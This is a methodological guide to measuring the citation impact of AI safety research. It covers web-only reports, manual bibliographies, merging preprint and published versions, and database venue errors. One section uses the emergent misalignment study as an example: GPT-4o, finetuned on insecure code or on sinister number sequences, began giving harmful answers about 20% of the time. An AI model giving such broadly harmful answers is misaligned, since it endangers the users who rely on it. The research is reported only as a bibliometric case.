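Starting from the workshop itself is usually easier, because organisers often list the accepted papers on its website or on OpenReview. A researcher can copy the titles, search for each one in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and note which have an arXiv version. Papers without one need the same treatment as web reports.

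*Dataset of citations from papers without DOIs* recovers some citations made by computer science papers that have no DOI, which can include workshop papers. It identifies the citing papers by their entries in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and can store the original text of each reference. A cited work is included only if it has a DOI or a DBLP entry, so the dataset can show that a workshop paper cited a conference paper, but not that it cited a typical forum post.

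### Recovering the citations

The first step is to list the ways authors might cite the work. They may name a person, an organisation or nobody as the author, shorten the title, or give only a web address. The table lists search terms for two web-only works, along with similar works that a search could return by mistake.

| Field | "Towards Monosemanticity" | "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
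| Author | Bricken (the first author); Anthropic; anonymous | Christiano; Cotra; Xu; Alignment Research Center; ARC; anonymous |
| Publication | Transformer Circuits Thread, in full or abbreviated | Alignment Research Center; Google Docs; Alignment Forum |
| Title | The short title; "Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning" | The short title; "How to Tell if Your Eyes Deceive You"; "ARC's First Technical Report" |
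| Web address | The folder name "monosemantic-features" | The shared document's identifier |
| Possible false hits | "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024), a later article in the same series | "Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" (2023), a separate paper |

The next step is to search the cited references. Web of Science has separate fields for author, publication and title. *Using Cited References Search in Web of Science*, a guide from the library of Singapore's National Institute of Education, notes that one work can appear under several variants because citing authors get details wrong or leave them out. The researcher selects every variant of the right work and opens the list of citing articles. In Scopus, the researcher runs the same searches and looks through the secondary documents.

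A count for RDKit, a free chemistry program, shows why it is important to search all the fields. RDKit had no formal publication that users could cite. In University of Alabama Libraries' *Finding Citations to Non-indexed Resources in Web of Science* (2021), a librarian describes searching for its name in each field:

| Field searched | Relevant variants | Citing articles |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 51 | 160 |
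| Publication | 7 | 13 |
| Title | 15 | 33 |

The three searches returned 206 articles, and the librarian removed six duplicates. A search of the title field alone would have found about a sixth of the remaining 200. Some references listed the author as "RDKit", others as its developer, Greg Landrum, and others as "[Anonymous]".

Finding references to a safety report may take longer than finding references to RDKit, whose name is so distinctive that almost any reference containing it is relevant. A search for "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also returns references to the later paper on "quirky" language models, and a search for Christiano's name with the year 2021 could match his other work.

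After that, the researcher can search for the exact title in Google Scholar, which searches the text of many papers as well as their titles. This can find papers that link to the report in a footnote but leave it out of the bibliography. Whether to count these papers is a matter of judgement, but the same rule should apply to every work in the study.

Searching Google Scholar with the "site:" operator is a poor way to check whether it covers a website. According to Google, the operator searches only the primary version of each paper, which may be on another site. Google recommends searching for a sample of titles instead.

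Before counting, the researcher has to merge the results from all the databases and remove duplicates. Matching by DOI is easiest. For documents without a DOI, the researcher can match titles after converting them to lower case and standardising the punctuation. Removing false hits requires checking the bibliographies of the citing papers, or at least those of the doubtful ones.

The final count should come with the date, search terms and databases used. Google Scholar counts can fall when citing papers go offline or a change in their format prevents Google's software from reading them. Corrections can take six months to more than a year to appear. The RDKit figure comes from a Web of Science search in January 2021, and the same search today could give a very different result.

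### Bibliographies built by hand

Searching for cited references works only if the researcher already knows which reports to look for. Several people have compiled lists of AI safety research that include work outside journals and conferences.

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) was the largest effort that also recorded citation counts. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare safety organisations and to give later researchers a starting point. The database aimed to include nearly all papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 that were linked to any of 17 organisations working at least partly on safety, about 360 items in total. It covered about 570 other items less systematically, including older work, blog posts and research from other organisations.

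To be included in the database, an item had to be motivated by the safety of transformative AI, contribute substantively to it and be written for researchers. It did not have to be peer reviewed. Anything good enough for arXiv met the quality threshold, but a blog or forum post also had to be notable in the field. Reports that an institution released without outside review counted as white papers, so a nonprofit's reports could be in the near-complete part of the database.

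The motivation rule requires a lot of judgement, because it excludes papers that would probably have been written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. In a comment on the EA Forum version of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel called papers by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and expected a later review to remove them. Riedel considered the work good but thought it would have existed anyway. A list built on this rule is useful for studying a research community, but it can leave out papers that safety researchers rely on.

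Riedel and Deibel took citation counts from Google Scholar with a plug-in for the reference manager Zotero, and entered some by hand where the plug-in found none or confused two papers. But 161 of the 358 web items in the database were posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the EA Forum, and Riedel noted that these don't collect citations on Google Scholar. He suggested using comments and upvotes to find the most notable posts, but those measure attention on a forum and can't be compared with citations.

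The database is now mainly useful for research up to 2020. *AI Safety Papers*, a website announced in 2021, made it easier to search.

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected research on AI alignment and analysed it with software that looks for patterns without labelled examples. They found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. They also noted that researchers use different media to share ideas faster, which makes the field hard for newcomers to survey. A bibliography limited to one medium would miss some of this work.

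A more recent list is the Shallow Review, a survey of safety research whose latest edition covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, the review groups work by research agenda, such as Anthropic's work on circuits inside language models. A paper can appear under several agendas, so anyone using the review as a bibliography has to remove duplicates first.

Researchers can also search each of the five databases for the titles on these lists to see how many it covers, though the result would apply only to the kinds of work the compilers chose to include.

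### Whether to include unreviewed work

Researchers have good reasons to leave unreviewed work out of a citation study. A forum post needs no review before it appears, and its author can change or delete it later. Posts also vary so much in length that counting each one as a publication can be misleading. Riedel and Deibel included blog posts in their database but left them out of most of their analysis because the posts had been collected too haphazardly.

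The main objection is that this excludes a lot of serious research. *Unintentional AI Safety Research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents said the Alignment Forum was their primary platform for sharing research. Forum users may have been more likely to answer, so the share could be lower among all safety researchers, but the survey still suggests that many researchers used the forum for their main work.

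Leaving out web content can reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel found that the 17 safety organisations produced 73 formal papers on technical safety in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Across all organisations, the number fell from 92 to 82. With blog posts included, the count rose from 125 to 161. This increase is weak evidence that research grew, because they selected posts so unevenly. The fall in formal papers is not good evidence that research declined either, since some of it may have moved to blogs.

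Peer review doesn't guarantee accurate citation data either. Borrego and Urbano describe a study of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the articles. Databases that use Crossref's data can count these false references as real citations.

A study of influence can rank unreviewed works and still be strict about which citations it counts. If 200 peer-reviewed papers cite a nonprofit report, the report has reached peer-reviewed research, even though it wasn't peer-reviewed itself. Counting citations from peer-reviewed papers separately from those in preprints and forum posts would identify such reports, as well as works cited mainly on forums.

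## Merging the versions of one paper

A safety paper may appear online as a preprint, in conference proceedings a few months later, and in a journal the year after. Together these versions form the paper's version group. If a database gives each version its own source record, it splits the paper's citations across three counts, and a ranking may use only the smallest.

### How software recognises two versions of one work

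The simplest evidence is a link recorded by an author or publisher. ArXiv asks authors to add a DOI or journal reference to a preprint once a journal or conference publishes the paper, but computer scientists, unlike physicists, usually don't. *PreprintResolver* (Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich, 2023) reports that 78% of arXiv's computer science preprints lacked any publication information in January 2023, compared with 23% of its physics preprints. Some of the 78% had no published version to link to, but many did.

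A study that relies on authors' own links to match versions would miss most safety papers. Traag (2021), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, matched arXiv preprints to journal articles using only the DOIs on arXiv, which existed for 54% of 1.34 million preprints. That was enough for a study mostly of physics and mathematics.

DataCite, where arXiv registers its DOIs, also has a field for related identifiers that can link two versions of a paper. But *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025), which describes how France tracks its open publications, warns that this field may not be enough to find every duplicate, so software may still have to compare titles and authors.

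Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* describes one such comparison. The software searches for a preprint's title and its authors' surnames and keeps only the journal articles it finds. It then scores each article on title similarity, author similarity and date. The date score is 1 if the article came out between one year before the preprint and three years after it, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average of the three. The software rejects any article below a minimum score and keeps the others only if they score nearly as well as the best one.

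Crossref tested the method on 3,000 journal articles, half of which had known preprints. The software found 94.7% of the true links, and 99.2% of the links it made were correct. Crossref then ran it on about 1.05 million preprints. It found 296,185 of the 311,124 links that publishers had already supplied, or 95%, close to the 94.7% in the test. It also found 330,826 links that no publisher had supplied, so publishers had recorded fewer than half of the known links.

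These figures don't apply to arXiv, because Crossref matched only preprints in its own registry. Crossref (2026) released a newer edition of the links in February, which extends to preprints from early 2025 but comes from the same registry. For safety papers, a better starting point is a dataset from COMET (2025), a collaborative project on publication data, which links 738,474 arXiv preprints to published versions and gives each link a confidence score. However, it can link only to works with a Crossref DOI, so it may have no link for a preprint that appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which don't have DOIs.

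Databases also differ in whether they combine the citations to all versions of a paper after finding a match. According to *Open, but Uncounted* (Donner, 2026), Google Scholar and specialist databases in astronomy and particle physics do, but Scopus and Web of Science do not.

### Splits, merges and wrong main records

A false split leaves one work spread over several records. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with two records in OpenAlex. One listed *Nature* as the source and had 3,729 citations. The other listed PubMed, a medical index that doesn't publish articles itself, and had 66,550.

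Merging the two records by adding their citation counts would probably make the error worse. The journal's website showed 3,473 citations, close to the figure on the *Nature* record, so most of the 66,550 citations probably belong to other works that OpenAlex has mistakenly attached to the PubMed record. The combined count would be about 70,000, roughly twenty times the journal's figure.

A false merge joins different works in one record. Replies and corrections are a common cause, because their titles often repeat the title of the original paper. Bloch and colleagues point out that authors also sometimes publish a conference paper and a journal article under the same title. The two may differ in content. Software that ignored subtitles or compared only the first few words could combine "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" with the later paper on "quirky" language models, whose title starts with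 the same words.

Even when a database merges the right versions, it can use the wrong one as the main record. The main record supplies the year, venue and document type, so an error can exclude a paper from a search limited to conference papers or a particular year. The citation count can also be too low. *Issue Report* (Nathan, 2026), posted on the OpenAlex forum in May 2026, describes a 2021 journal article that OpenAlex labelled as a preprint. The article had 2 citations in OpenAlex, 20 in Web of Science, 23 in Scopus and 27 in Google Scholar. Another user noticed that the record linked to the preprint's PDF and guessed that OpenAlex had created the record before the journal version came out.

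### "Attention Is All You Need"

The best-documented case of a wrong main record involves "Attention Is All You Need", one of the most cited papers in AI. It introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, at NeurIPS in 2017. In December 2025, Srivatsa asked the OpenAlex forum why a 2020 article seemed to cite a paper from 2025 (*Older works referencing newer works*, 2025). The cited paper was "Attention Is All You Need", which OpenAlex dated to 2025 and listed as a preprint with fewer than 7,000 citations. Google Scholar had about 70 versions of the paper and more than 200,000 citations.

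Two forum members, Gabor Schubert and Samuel Mok, traced the date to LangTaoSha, a Chinese preprint server. People had apparently uploaded copies of the paper there without permission. The server registered eight DOIs with Crossref and gave the upload date as the publication date. All eight now lead to dead pages. OpenAlex assigned one of these DOIs to its record of the paper and copied its date and document type.

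The 2020 article correctly listed the NeurIPS proceedings from 2017. It gave no DOI, and Schubert found none in Crossref's copy of the reference either. Crossref had no record of anyone citing the DOI that OpenAlex chose.

A wrong DOI explains the wrong date but doesn't fully explain the low count. Google Scholar's wider coverage accounts for some of the difference but not most of it, because even Web of Science already had 52,971 citations to the paper in October 2024, according to Donner. OpenAlex must have lost tens of thousands of citations from papers it indexes, possibly because a reference dated 2017 is a poor match for a record dated 2025.

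Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They suggest that OpenAlex keeps versions of the paper as separate records and divides the citations among them. Both explanations could be true. Their study, posted in May 2026, reported 6,466 citations in OpenAlex and 206,819 in Google Scholar. They don't say when they took these counts, but the figures suggest that OpenAlex had not repaired the record by early 2026.

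Many safety papers are vulnerable to the same error, because they also appeared in proceedings without DOIs. Schubert proposed looking for works with many citations from documents older than the work itself. He tried this on book chapters that OpenAlex dated to 2025 and found that most of the highly cited ones had hundreds or thousands of citations from earlier years. Anyone with a list of safety papers can run the same check. A few early citations are normal for a paper that circulated as a preprint, but a large number usually means the date is wrong.

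### Preprint citations that Web of Science leaves out

Donner measured how many citations published papers lose when a database ignores references to their preprints. In an October 2024 copy of the Web of Science Core Collection, he looked at cited references that Web of Science had not linked to any source record. He kept those that named one of ten preprint servers, including arXiv, or had "preprint", "working paper" or "discussion paper" in the publication field. This left about 4.4 million candidates, 2.8 million of them references to arXiv.

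He then compared each candidate with the source records in Web of Science. A match had to meet three conditions:

- The author's surname and given name or initials were identical.
- The year in the reference was no later than the year of the published paper.
- The titles scored above 0.9 on Jaro-Winkler similarity, which gives extra weight to the opening letters, and above 0.88 on Levenshtein similarity, which falls with each letter that has to be added, deleted or replaced to turn one title into the other.

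Donner also removed references with words such as "reply" or "correction" in the title, because they had produced false matches.

He matched 1,121,172 references, about a quarter of the candidates, to 393,705 published papers. None of these citations were in the papers' official counts. The papers had about 18.9 million regular citations, so the uncounted preprint citations added only about 6% overall, but they were spread very unevenly. About 56,000 papers, or 14%, had more preprint citations than regular ones, averaging 3.6 preprint citations and 1.0 regular citation.

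The true number of lost citations is higher. Donner chose strict thresholds that produced almost no false matches in his trials, but he doesn't know how many real matches they missed. A paper whose title changed substantially or whose first author changed would not appear in his results. Many of the unmatched candidates are probably preprints with no published version in Web of Science, such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

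Of the preprint citations, 29% appeared in the year the preprint came out and 34% in the following year. Only about 6% appeared five or more years later. A young field can therefore lose more citations than an old one, because a larger share of its citations date from the months when only the preprint existed.

The largest losses were mostly in AI. The table shows five of the ten papers with the most preprint citations in Donner's data, with the two counts added together.

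| Paper | Regular citations | Preprint citations | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 28,357 | 10,666 | 39,023 |
| Generative Adversarial Networks | 5,862 | 1,399 | 7,261 |
| GPT-3 ("Language Models are Few-Shot Learners") | 3,531 | 1,614 | 5,145 |
| RoBERTa | 2,901 | 4,842 | 7,743 |
| Segment Anything | 385 | 970 | 1,355 |

OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 has 3,531 regular citations, compared with 2,901 for the paper on RoBERTa, a retrained version of Google's language model BERT. Including preprint citations puts the RoBERTa paper ahead, with 7,743 to the GPT-3 paper's 5,145. The RoBERTa paper also overtakes "Generative Adversarial Networks", which had twice as many regular citations as it did.

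The RoBERTa row is a problem, however, because the paper is known mainly as a preprint, and it is unclear what published version Web of Science could have indexed. Donner's table lists the first author, Yinhan Liu, and the year, 2019, but no venue, so the source record can't be identified from it. That record may be a genuine version of the paper or an entry Web of Science created in error.

If the 2,901 regular citations belong to another work, RoBERTa has only its 4,842 preprint citations, and GPT-3 stays ahead with 5,145. Anyone using this example as evidence should first check the record in Web of Science.

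The row for "Generative Adversarial Networks" is dated 2020, although the work first appeared at NeurIPS in 2014 under a slightly different title. The row probably refers to the version that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2020. If so, even the sum leaves out citations to the original conference paper.

### A procedure for merging

A researcher with a list of safety papers can merge their versions in five steps:

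1. Collect the arXiv number and any DOI for each record, along with known links between versions, and group the records that these connect.
2. Standardise the remaining titles and look for ones that are the same or nearly the same.
3. Compare the authors' surnames, allowing for a few additions or omissions.
4. Check that the years are plausible, for example by applying Crossref's limits of one year before the preprint and three years after it.
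5. Read the doubtful cases, starting with the comments on the arXiv page and the abstracts.

In some fields, matching identifiers is enough to find most duplicates. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, removed the vast majority of its duplicates by DOI alone. It then compared titles, but accepted a match only if the years and surnames also agreed, because many transport papers use the same terms. Safety papers have the same problem, since many of their titles include "alignment" and "language models".

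There is no standard threshold for how much two titles can differ and still count as a match. *PreprintResolver* allows a difference of less than 5% of the characters, and Donner's limit works out to about 12%. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) allows 25%, but requires the same publication year and the same order of surnames. It used this rule to match entries for the same paper in two databases. The same-year requirement would fail to match many preprints to their published versions, such as a preprint posted in November for a conference the next summer.

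*PreprintResolver* is the most useful model for safety research because Bloch and colleagues built it for arXiv papers in computer science.

The user enters an arXiv number, and the software retrieves the title, authors and any DOI from arXiv. It then searches DBLP, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for a published version.

The tool applies a lenient test to a result that a database has linked to the arXiv number. The result must have a venue and a publication type, must not be the preprint itself, and must not have a conflicting DOI. If the tool found the result by searching for the title, it also requires nearly identical titles and more than 70% of the authors in common. This is sensible because a recorded link is good evidence of a match even if the title has changed.

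Bloch and colleagues tested the tool on 1,000 computer science preprints that had no publication information on arXiv, all from before 2022. It found a published version for 603 of them:

| Database | Preprints with a published version found |
|---|---:|
| DBLP | 511 |
| Semantic Scholar | 487 |
| Crossref | 468 |
| OpenAlex | 299 |
| Any of the four | 603 |

Only 186 preprints had a match in all four databases, and each database had some matches that the others lacked. A researcher who used OpenAlex alone would have found about half as many published versions as one who used all four. OpenAlex has changed a lot since this 2023 test, so its share could be quite different now.

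Bloch and colleagues then checked 100 of the 603 results by hand, and all 100 had at least one plausible match. For nine preprints, the tool returned two different results, and in three of those cases at least one result was wrong or impossible to trace. They concluded that the tool suits individual searches that a person reviews but is less suitable for processing papers in bulk.

The test gives little information about how many published versions the tool missed. Some of the other 397 preprints were probably never published, and others may have changed title. arXiv comments could help with these, since they listed the correct journal or conference for 46 of the 100 preprints in the manual check.

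*PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025) sorts preprints from the biology server bioRxiv into published papers, papers that exist only as preprints, and a grey zone, which two people checked. A study of a few hundred safety papers could handle doubtful cases the same way in a day or two and report how often the two people disagreed.

After merging, the researcher must choose which details to keep. The French monitor gives Crossref's data priority for the main fields and combines lists, such as keywords and affiliations, from all its sources. This usually works well, but the wrong date for "Attention Is All You Need" came from Crossref. It is safer to keep the earliest credible date for the group and store each version's own date, venue and identifier beside it.

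### A safety paper that changed its title

Research on "emergent misalignment" is a hard test for this procedure. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They posted a preprint in February 2025 and published a paper at ICML later that year, both under the title "Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs". In January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues published "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment" in *Nature*.

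The first step doesn't connect any of the three by DOI, because the preprint has a DOI from arXiv, the *Nature* article has one from its publisher, and the ICML paper has none. The second and third steps match the preprint to the ICML paper, which has the same title and authors.

The *Nature* article fails the title test under every threshold above, including the 25% limit. Its author list would pass, because it adds only one person to the original eight. Its year would pass under Crossref's limits but fail under a rule requiring the same year. Software that relies on titles would therefore keep the *Nature* article separate from the earlier paper, and only a recorded link or a human reader would connect the two.

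It is harder to decide whether to connect the ICML paper and the *Nature* article. The *Nature* article repeats the main finding, that the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. But it also includes new experiments. In one, models trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, also became misaligned. In others, Betley and colleagues tracked how misalignment developed during training, and found it in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They call the ICML paper their "previous work" and cite it in the reference list.

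This is good evidence that the *Nature* article is a separate work, so a ranking of individual papers should list it separately. A study of how far the idea of emergent misalignment has spread should combine all three versions, because later authors may cite any of them for the original finding. If the two choices give very different ranks, the researcher should report both ranks.

### When versions should stay apart

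Most preprints are much closer to their published versions than this. Donner cites Martin Klein and colleagues, who compared the text of arXiv and bioRxiv preprints with the later journal articles and found the vast majority largely indistinguishable. A smaller study of 40 social science papers found slight to moderate changes. Neither study was specific to machine learning conferences, and Donner leaves open how many preprints change enough to count as different works.

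The case against merging is that a preprint has not been through peer review. Some researchers argue that nobody should cite preprints except to criticise them. If reviewers made the authors correct a major error, a citation to the preprint may rely on a claim that is no longer in the published version. But for the many papers that barely change, a citation to the preprint is as good a sign of influence as a citation to the final version.

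A practical test is to check whether a few sentences citing one version would still be accurate if they cited the other. A sentence saying that training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment could cite either the ICML paper or the *Nature* article. A sentence about the number sequences, which are among the new results, fits the *Nature* article better. If many citing sentences fit only one version, the versions should stay separate.

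A preprint keeps the same arXiv number and arXiv DOI when its authors revise it, so a citation may refer to a text quite different from the current one. The citing paper's date is the best clue to which revision its authors read.

### Counting each citing paper once

Adding the citation counts of a paper's preprint and published version includes a citing paper twice if it cites both. Duplicate records of the citing papers inflate the sum further.

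Suppose 500 documents cite a safety preprint and 300 cite its conference version, with 60 citing both. Adding the two counts gives 800, but only 740 distinct documents cite the paper. If 100 of those are preprints whose published versions are also on the list, only 640 distinct works cite the paper, so the sum is 25% too high.

The solution is to combine the lists of citing documents rather than the counts. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets of works that cite each version, then:

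merged count = |C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ|

The symbol ∪ means that a work in several sets appears only once in the combined set, and the vertical bars mean the number of works in that set. The researcher has to merge the versions of the citing works first, using the same rules as for the cited papers, and should also remove any citation from one version to another. If a study merges the emergent misalignment papers, for example, the *Nature* article's citation of the ICML paper becomes a case of the merged paper citing itself.

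References that give an arXiv number are easy to assign to the right group, even if the title has changed. Traag searched more than half a billion references in Scopus for text in the format of an arXiv number and found about 4.7 million. Only references with neither an arXiv number nor a DOI need to be matched by title.

The separate counts for each version are still worth keeping, because publication can itself attract citations. Traag compared the rates at which papers gained citations before and after publication, and estimated that a physics article with about 200 citations in *Nature* would have had fewer than 10 if it had stayed on arXiv. The estimate is very uncertain and may not hold for machine learning, where researchers read arXiv closely. But a merged count for a safety paper in *Nature* may partly reflect the journal's large readership.

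Donner's sums for GPT-3 and RoBERTa could also include some papers twice, since he did not check for papers that cite both versions. This is unlikely to change their order. RoBERTa leads by 2,598 citations, so GPT-3 would tie with it only if about 90% of the papers behind RoBERTa's 2,901 regular citations also cited the RoBERTa preprint.

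## Assigning papers to conferences and workshops

After merging the versions of a safety paper, a researcher has to decide which venue (conference, workshop or journal) it belongs to. Counting the safety papers at NeurIPS depends on knowing the venue, as does comparing a safety paper with others from the same conference. Databases often omit the venue of machine learning papers or get it wrong. The problem is most serious for machine learning's three largest general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

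### Why venue labels go missing

A publisher that registers a DOI for a conference paper normally supplies the name of the proceedings, so databases that use the registry's data also receive the venue. ICML doesn't register DOIs for its papers, and neither does OpenReview, which hosts ICLR's accepted papers. ICLR lists ISBNs for its proceedings from 2017 to 2025 but has no ISSN, the number that identifies a journal or series. It has page numbers for only some years, and its official proceedings website includes only 2024 to 2026.

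If a paper has no DOI, a database has to find the venue elsewhere, and often the arXiv record is all it has. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that about 80% of the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers from 2022 to 2024 in Semantic Scholar had an arXiv number. Computer scientists seldom add publication details to their arXiv records later. Physicists have more reason to do so, because INSPIRE, the main database for particle physics, copies the details automatically. If a team posts a safety paper in February and presents it at ICML in July, a database that doesn't connect the two versions will still list it under arXiv years later.

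Even when a database finds a paper's venue, it may not match it to the right conference, because the same venue can appear under several names. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) was abbreviated NIPS until 2018, and the computer science bibliography DBLP includes both abbreviations on its page for the conference. The proceedings have a third name, *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*. ICML papers appear in the series *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR), which DBLP also lists as "JMLR Workshop and Conference Proceedings". ETH Zurich's listing for the series gives both PMLR and ICML as the venue of an ICML 2022 paper.

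The publication database of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a New York hospital, has three entries for the NeurIPS proceedings: one for *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* and two for the 2023 volume, which have the same title but different publishers. A search under any one of them could miss papers filed under the other two. The database lists PMLR as "Unknown (2640-3498)", where the number is PMLR's ISSN.

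Some papers have two venues. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal, but according to its *Accepted papers* page, it has a certificate for papers suited to a joint track at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, where authors can present work already published in a journal. A database could reasonably file such a paper under either the journal or the conference.

Databases can also assign a paper to a conference that hasn't accepted it. In *A hallucinated NeurIPS citation propagated into OpenReview and Google Scholar* (May 2026), the computer scientist Aaron Roth described a paper whose citation details placed it at NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet announced its decisions. OpenReview and Google Scholar both had this error in the entries they supply for reference lists. This is a single case, but it shows that agreement between those two sources doesn't prove a conference accepted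 a paper.

### Filters, comparisons and workshops

When a database files a conference paper under arXiv, the most obvious effect is that venue filters miss it. A search for ICML papers that mention "alignment" will not return an ICML paper filed this way, however many citations it has.

Assigning a paper to the wrong venue also distorts comparisons within a field, though less visibly. These comparisons often divide a paper's citation count by the average for its conference and year, because some venues attract more citations than others. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) compared matched papers on natural language processing (NLP) and estimated that a paper at a general machine learning conference receives 75–118% more citations than it would have at a specialist NLP one. A safety paper on language models could appear at either kind, so if a database lists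 it under the wrong one, its citation count is divided by the wrong average.

A few highly cited papers can also greatly raise a conference's average. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counted 414,779 citations to 2,540 papers at NAACL, an NLP conference. The average was 163 citations per paper, but the median was only 26. If a database moved one paper with 100,000 citations from NAACL to arXiv, the conference's average would fall to 124, and every other NAACL paper's citation count would be about 30% higher relative to that average.

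Distinguishing workshop papers from main-track papers is especially important for safety research, because much of it first appears at workshops. ICLR had 40 workshops in 2025. If a database lists a workshop paper under the main conference, the paper appears to have passed a stricter review than it did. Databases can't use the series name to separate ICML conference papers from workshop papers, because PMLR publishes both under the same ISSN and distinguishes them only by volume.

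### The MasterSet audit

The best measurement of these errors comes from *MasterSet* (Ratul, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing software that recommends papers to cite. It has 153,373 papers from 15 venues, all collected from the venues' official websites. To justify collecting them this way, Ratul and colleagues checked how well Semantic Scholar would have worked as the source instead.

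They queried Semantic Scholar's API for papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and AAAI (a long-running general AI conference) for every year they had collected, then compared the results with the official lists. They called a record "spurious" if it didn't correspond to a main-conference paper in the proceedings, and a paper "missing" if it was in the proceedings but not in the API's response.

| Conference | Missing papers | Worst year for missing papers | Spurious records | Worst year for spurious records | Period |
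|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2,105 | 351 in 2023 | 2,622 | 381 in 2023 | 2000–2024 |
| ICML | 5,890 | 427 in 2023 | 2,662 | 485 in 2023 | 2013–2025 |
| ICLR | 6,343 | 1,295 in 2024 | 6,677 | 1,515 in 2024 | 2013–2025 |
| AAAI | 6,715 | 806 in 2023 | 7,861 | 1,231 in 2023 | 2010–2025 |
| Total | 21,053 | | 19,822 | | |

Every conference had errors in every year. The spurious records included whole proceedings volumes listed as papers, workshop and symposium papers listed under the main conference's name, and duplicates created when Semantic Scholar mixed up preprints and published versions.

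For NeurIPS, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. MasterSet has 28,829 NeurIPS papers from 2000 to 2025, and 5,803 of these are from 2025, which leaves 23,026 for the years in the audit:

papers correctly returned = 23,026 − 2,105 = 20,921

records returned in all = 20,921 + 2,622 = 23,543

The search missed 9% of the papers, and 11% of the records it returned didn't belong. These errors nearly cancel out, so the total is only 2% too high, and a researcher who checked it against the official number would probably be satisfied. If safety papers were typical, a search for 100 of them at NeurIPS would find 91 and add 11 papers that don't belong. The error for safety papers could be larger because so much safety work appears at workshops.

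ICLR is a more extreme case. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a separate database with 11,384 ICLR papers from 2013 to 2025. By that count, the search missed more than half of the papers, but its total was only about 3% too high.

Ratul and colleagues attribute the extreme missing counts for 2024 and 2025 to indexing lag, meaning Semantic Scholar had not yet added the papers. They say they therefore left both years out of the worst-year columns, but the ICLR row lists 2024 as the worst year. Either they didn't apply the exclusion to that row or the caption is wrong.

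Lag probably does explain much of the ICML figure. No ICML year up to 2023 had more than 427 missing papers, so those 11 years account for at most 4,697 of the 5,890, and at least 1,193 must date from 2024 or 2025. Search engines can lag too. PMLR warns on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that Google often indexes only part of a large volume in the first months.

Lag is a weaker explanation for ICLR 2024, which took place that May. MasterSet already included papers from ICLR 2026, so the audit probably came well over a year after the 2024 conference. Lag also can't explain the 1,515 spurious records for ICLR 2024.

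### Missing papers or missing labels

*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* appears to report the opposite result. Ma and colleagues collected the titles of 60,406 main-track papers for 2014 to 2024 from the official websites of seven conferences, including NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI but not ICML. They found 99.3% of the papers in Semantic Scholar and took citation counts for the other 430 or so from OpenAlex.

The two results are compatible if Semantic Scholar has the papers but a search by venue doesn't return them. The published figures allow a rough test. The worst years for AAAI, NeurIPS and ICLR in the MasterSet audit have 806 + 351 + 1,295 = 2,452 missing papers, and all fall within the period that Ma and colleagues studied. Even if all 430 papers that Ma and colleagues couldn't match were among these, about 2,000 of the 2,452, or 82%, would have had a record in Semantic Scholar.

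That is good evidence that most of the papers weren't absent, although the two teams' lists may differ slightly, particularly for AAAI, which has many separate tracks. The reason the venue search failed is less clear. Ma and colleagues required identical titles and also used "venue and year constraints", but don't explain how strict these were. If a match required the correct venue label, most labels must have been right, and the fault would lie in how Ratul and colleagues searched. They don't give their exact query or explain how they compared the results with the official lists. If they compared titles, a paper with a slightly different title in Semantic Scholar would count as both missing and spurious.

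Wrong years may cause as many of these errors as wrong venues. Authors submit papers to ICLR in the autumn and to AAAI in the summer, for conferences held the following year. If Semantic Scholar dates a paper by its preprint, a search for ICLR 2024 would miss papers posted in late 2023 and return papers posted in 2024 for the 2025 conference. This would produce large and roughly equal numbers of missing and spurious papers at ICLR and AAAI, and fewer at NeurIPS, where submission and conference fall in the same year. The table fits that pattern, but Ratul and colleagues don't mention this cause, and nobody seems to have tested it.

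Ratul and colleagues have released their lists of papers, so someone could search Semantic Scholar by title for 100 of the missing ones in an afternoon. This would settle the matter by showing whether each paper has a record and, if so, which venue and year are listed. Until then, the safest conclusion is that searching for known titles finds nearly all papers, but filtering by conference and year misses more of them.

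Semantic Scholar encourages the less reliable method, browsing by venue. Kinney and colleagues describe its database as storing venues as separate entities linked to their papers. In its January 2023 *Release Notes*, Semantic Scholar announced pages where users can browse a venue's papers, but these pages miss any paper that isn't linked to its venue.

### Conference labels in OpenAlex

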